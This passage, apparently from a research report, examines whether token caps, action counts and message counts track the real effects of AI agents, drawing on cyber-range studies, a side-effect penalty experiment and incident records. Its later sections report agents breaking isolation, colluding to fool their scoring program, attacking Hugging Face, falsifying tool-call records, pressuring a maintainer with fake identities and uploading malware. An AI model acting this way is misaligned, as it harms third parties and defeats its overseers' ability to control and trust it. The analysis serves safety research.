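Here $B$ is the budget and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling then adds about 5 percentage points, so halving the cap from 50 million would lower the success rate only from 30 to about 25 percent. A designer who wants a much lower success rate has to cut the budget by a large factor. The expense would hardly limit an agent at these budgets, because an average run with the full 50 million tokens cost around 10 dollars.

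Progress varied more between models than between token budgets in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved performance by at most 59 percent.

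By a rough calculation, cancelling the newer model's advantage would have required a token budget at least 25 times smaller, or 400,000 tokens at most. If a tenfold increase in budget adds at most 59 percent to Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps, each factor of ten accounts for no more than 5.8 steps, and the model would have to lose 8.1 steps to fall back to 1.7. The estimate assumes that the logarithmic relationship continues below the budgets tested, which it may not.

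On a separate set of AISI tasks, a much tighter cap stopped limiting the newest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Under the same cap, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

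The cap still made some difference. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks on every attempt, and it completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Without a cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

Versions of a model with the same name can differ in what they can do with a given budget. An early version of Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower, although AISI found that its performance on the ranges was still rising at 100 million tokens. A later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. An operator who set a cap after testing the early version would have had to test again.

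Token use tracks one kind of effect fairly well, the length of the task an agent can complete. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an AISI analysis of 289 software and cyber tasks in which the number of tokens an agent needs rises as a power of the time a human expert needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. This supports capping tokens, since a limit of a few million should rule out most week-long projects. But cutting the cap a thousandfold shortens the longest possible task only about sixtyfold, from an hour to a minute.

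How much a cap restricts an agent depends on the subject too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with far larger token budgets than usual on seven sets of tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, by 11.7 points. On medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens increased the average score by only 0.3 points. A cap of 20,000 tokens would therefore hold back an agent that helps mathematicians but barely affect one that gives medical advice, even if the advice is dangerous.

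A model can achieve more with the same number of tokens when it receives outside information. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. Further attempts added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 when a program told them whether each answer was right. The models' token budget doesn't include the program's contribution.

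Progress in a cyber range is a rough measure of influence. The best run in AISI's comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole attack. All of the damage may also come after step 22, so a small difference in tokens near the end could matter more than a large one at the start.

### A penalty on influence in a grid game

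The persuasion and cyber studies limited effort and measured how the effects changed. An older paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), penalized a measure of influence and checked the side effects separately. It tested AUP, which penalizes changes in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, in a game called SafeLife.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. An agent moves around the grid, creates and destroys cells, and earns a reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which do not affect the reward and which the agent can destroy just by walking past.

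Turner and colleagues generated the agent's single auxiliary goal automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a small neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent then spent a million steps learning how each action affected this goal, and another 3.9 million training on its real task with the AUP penalty in force.

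The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each game with how they would have developed without the agent. The agent never saw this score. The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, but had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns, easy version | 28% | slightly higher |
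| Build gray patterns, with more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build gray patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task and sometimes improved the reward, perhaps because it happened to guide the agent's learning usefully. A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, led to fewer side effects in two of the four tasks but less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

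The number of steps in a game was a bad guide to its side effects. In the version with more green cells, the AUP agent took about 780 steps per game, about 65 percent more than the unpenalized agent's 472, but did less damage. With randomly appearing cells, the AUP agent took a third fewer steps than the unpenalized agent and also did less damage. A penalty per step would therefore have favoured the more destructive behaviour in the first task and the less destructive behaviour in the second.

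The results were sensitive to the settings. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, the AUP agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalized agent, compared with 28 percent in the first set. Five times the usual penalty made the agent more cautious, and any higher penalty made it stop moving. The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in AUP's earlier, simpler tests.

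SafeLife also leaves out the situations where the objections to AUP are strongest. It contains no people to deceive or persuade, and the agent can't build a helper. Turner and colleagues mention that an agent in another environment might affect distant things without changing its own abilities, so the penalty would miss those effects. They also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. When they trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to rise, although the AUP agents still caused fewer than the unpenalized ones.

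### Correlations with and without pressure on the measure

As the evacuation notice showed, a correlation between effort and effect in ordinary runs can break down once a penalty rewards the agent for lowering its effort. If $\pi_\lambda$ is the behaviour that an agent learns at price $\lambda$ and $E$ is its effect on the world, the designer needs

$$E(\pi_\lambda) \text{ to fall as } \lambda \text{ rises}$$

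A strong correlation at $\lambda = 0$ doesn't guarantee this, so it matters how much pressure each experiment put on its measure.

| Measure and effect | What the experiment found | Pressure on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and opinion change | rises with the logarithm of size | none |
| Number of claims and opinion change | strong correlation | none |
| Words per message and opinion change | four fifths fewer words, 30% less effect | a limit in the prompt, no training |
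| Tokens and cyber progress | rises with the logarithm of the budget | an enforced cap, no training |
| AUP penalty and damage to green cells | less damage on all four tasks | the agent trained to lower the penalty |

The word limit and the token caps partly test whether the measure can be gamed, since a model has to use its remaining words or tokens better to succeed. But the models were not trained over many attempts to learn which words or tokens had the most effect. The denser claims in the shortened messages suggest that models adapt somewhat even without such training. A model trained under the same limit and rewarded for each opinion it changed could probably recover more of the lost 30 percent. Selecting the most persuasive replies has already worked without a word limit.

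Only the SafeLife agents learned to lower a measure while researchers tracked the damage separately, and that measure was a form of influence rather than effort. Other experiments train models to reduce effort by using fewer tokens or tool calls, but they record accuracy on questions, not side effects. A direct test would train a model to persuade people, with a penalty for each token, and record how many people it persuaded, what they did afterwards and how much of what it told them was false.

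## Records of deployed agents and of single acts with large consequences

Records of deployed agents can't replace that test, because nobody varied a penalty on the agents' effort. But they cover real systems, where some actions are irreversible.

### Risk across a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' programs made through Claude, the company's family of language models. Claude rated each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and for how independently the agent was acting. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings within each group.

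| Type of tool call | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

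An action count gives every call in this table the same weight. Of the nearly one million calls in the sample, about 8,000 (0.8 percent) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The agents could have made 99 percent fewer calls and still made all of these.

A penalty per action might also lead an agent to drop useful actions first, because rereading a file, running another test or asking a question is easy to skip. If questions count as actions, the penalty discourages them. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped on its own, 11 percent of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

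The risk ratings can't establish that 0.8 percent of calls carry most of the risk. They only support comparisons, and a 6 does not mean six times as much risk as a 1, so nobody can add them up to work out each call's share. Most emails to customers also do no harm. Counting only irreversible actions would not fix the action count either, because forty polite requests can't be unsent and would still count forty times as much as one false evacuation notice.

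Anthropic sampled calls at random, so an agent that makes 500 calls to finish a job is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that finishes in a single call. The sample therefore underrepresents agents that do a lot with few actions. Anthropic also had to judge each call without seeing the whole sequence it belonged to, and left out types of call that too few customers made. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, which the researchers could not separate from real use.

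One result supports limiting the number of actions. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, and Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. If an agent is limited to ten actions, its supervisor has at most ten things to check. The limit helps because it makes oversight easier, not because the number of actions is linked to their effect, and the benefit disappears if the agent packs a thousand commands into one action.

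Elapsed time is also hard to interpret in these records. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic warns that duration is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because faster models and helpers working in parallel both shorten it. Opus 4.6's fast mode writes 2.5 times as quickly, so it could produce 2.5 times as much text within the same time limit.

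### Nineteen actions and one upload

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the 19 in a single sustained effort.

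In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had approved the code, the count would still have been 19, but the code could have reached everyone who used the project.

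The number 19 is also a count of actions, not tool calls. Creating a false identity or sending someone a deceptive message can take many calls, so AISI's reviewers had to decide where one action ended and the next began, and two reviewers might well divide the same calls differently.

One agent left behind accounts and other material, with instructions for reusing them, and agents in later runs found and used them. A penalty applied to each run separately would penalize the first agent for setting up the accounts but not the later agents for using them.

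Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports similar events. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six that led to break-ins at three real organizations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. This gave the model a way into the company's systems, although it had not known the company existed when it uploaded the package. The scanner's automation increased the upload's effect, and the registry's security systems limited the damage by removing the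 package. If they had taken a day to remove it, the same single action would probably have had more victims.

Before the upload, however, the model had gone to great lengths to obtain an account on the registry. A penalty on the whole run would have covered that preparation, and a tight cap might have ended the run before the upload. This favors effort budgets, though they would not help with an agent that inherits an account, as the later agents in AISI's tests did.

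In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Counting the targets contacted would make this run look far larger than the upload. The number of systems affected is also a poor guide to harm. The incident that Anthropic considers most serious involved just one organization, where four runs of Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

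### High activity with a large effect

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. Many had tasks they could not complete by permitted means, and they worked together to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

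METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face each published figures. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, and OpenAI described the extent of the intrusion in a technical report.

| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | METR |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | METR |
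| Messages and files on the board | over 70,000 | METR |
| Separate entries that made up those messages and files | about 1.2 million | METR |
| Attacker actions that Hugging Face could recover | about 17,600 | Schneier |
| Groups into which Hugging Face sorted those actions | about 6,280 | Schneier |
| Hugging Face production workers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
| Private code repositories that agents downloaded | 4 | OpenAI |

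The first six rows measure activity, with values from hundreds to more than a million. Agents broke each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so the same traffic comes to 70,000 items or 1.2 million, depending on the unit. The last two rows measure part of the effect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

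Activity and effect did rise together. The message rate peaked on 11 July, the day agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon about 60 percent of the traffic was about the attack. Anyone watching the message rate would have had reason to investigate.

High volume had already exposed a problem. On 4 July, sustained agent activity overloaded the internal software store that agents had been using to communicate, making it unavailable. The resulting alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. Staff took it offline and tightened the restrictions, but cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents set up a new message board the next day. An activity count can work as an alarm, at least when agents have no reason to keep it low and people respond to it fully.

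A few messages in the incident had much more effect than the rest. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials and posted them for the others. Early the next day, it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent confirmed the weakness on the board, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to pursue it. One coordinating agent sent about 10 percent of all work assignments during its active periods, although about 1,200 agents used the board. METR checked a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

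These messages had such an effect because hundreds of agents were ready to act on them. An agent had started another message board about five hours before the main one, but it was used far less, so no post there could have redirected hundreds of agents.

A budget for each agent would have been a weak limit on the group. The agents sent about 58 messages and files each on average. A cap of 100 per agent would have allowed 120,000 in total, well above what they sent, although it would have restricted the busiest coordinators. Agents also shared discoveries, so one agent's search could save hundreds of others the effort.

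Some of the agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left for their own tasks and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin those tasks but would help the group. An agent near its limit has little to lose, so a budget can make the end of a run more dangerous if the agent can be useful to others that still have budget.

These records are incomplete. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and estimates that they cover a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Resets erased parts of many transcripts, and Hugging Face's total includes only the actions it could recover. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The cases METR found were small tests, but they mean that the number of calls can be correct even when the record of what they did is false. METR also relied on AI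 agents to analyse most of the material and caught them making mistakes, so its figures are estimates.

### Leverage in the surroundings

Two incidents without AI agents make the gap between act and effect easier to see, because each began with one message or one update.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false twelve-word report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1 percent within minutes, which removed about 136 billion dollars from the value of the companies in the S&P 500 index. Prices recovered within minutes as the agency and the White House denied the report.

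The same twelve words from an unknown account would probably have had no effect on the market. People trusted AP, and some trading programs reacted to headlines without waiting for a person to confirm them. The recovery was fast partly because reporters in the White House could see that nothing had happened.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update of its software to customers' Windows computers and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and staff had to repair a large number by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

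CrowdStrike had sent updates of the same type in March and April without trouble. According to its own analysis, the July update was the first to trigger a fault already present in the receiving software. A log of CrowdStrike's actions would have shown another routine update. The machines were set up to accept such updates automatically, and CrowdStrike sent this one to all of them at once.

A rough formula separates what the actor does from what the surroundings contribute:

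$$\text{leverage} \approx \frac{N \, p \, h}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the measured effort of the act, $N$ is the number of people or machines it reaches, $p$ is the share of them that act on it, and $h$ is the average harm to each of those. An effort measure records only $c$. For the CrowdStrike update, $N$ was in the millions, and $p$ was high because the machines installed it automatically. Anthropic's package ran on 15 systems, so $Np$ was 15. The malicious code in AISI's tests first needed approval from one maintainer, who refused it, so $p$ was zero.

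Trust and automation raise $p$, and connections between machines raise $N$. The content of the act also matters. A correct update sent to the same 8.5 million machines would have done no harm, and a false report about the weather would not have moved share prices. Leverage depends on the act's content together with $p$ and $N$, so no one can calculate it from the act alone.

Some of the missing information is available in advance. CrowdStrike knew roughly how many computers its updates reached, and anyone could have guessed that a news agency's report of an attack on the president would affect markets. Some is hard to foresee, such as the security scanner that ran Anthropic's package or the hidden fault in CrowdStrike's software. The surroundings can also change while the act stays the same. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, which lowers $N$ for a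 faulty file without changing the effort of sending it.

### How often small acts have large effects

People investigated these incidents because something had gone wrong or an agent had behaved alarmingly. The incidents show that an act that takes little effort can have a large effect, but they don't show how likely this is, because millions of tweets and software updates have no serious consequences and never become case studies.

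Anthropic's review at least includes the uneventful runs. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is roughly 1,900 times as high. This is expected because AISI gave every agent open internet access and counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which an agent broke into a real organization. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where providers' safeguards are normally on.

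Some quiet incidents probably never enter the record. Anthropic's review covered three organizations, and the two that the company had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the intrusions only because it went back through old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure.

None of these agents had learned to keep its messages, calls or tokens low, which is a bigger obstacle to judging effort penalties. OpenAI describes the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as highly persistent, and its agents gained nothing by communicating less. With a penalty per message, they might have given up early or attacked with far fewer messages, much as models in the persuasion experiments packed more claims into fewer words. The posts that METR identifies as turning points would have added very little to the penalty, but the agents may have needed many of the other 70,000 to find out what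 to post.
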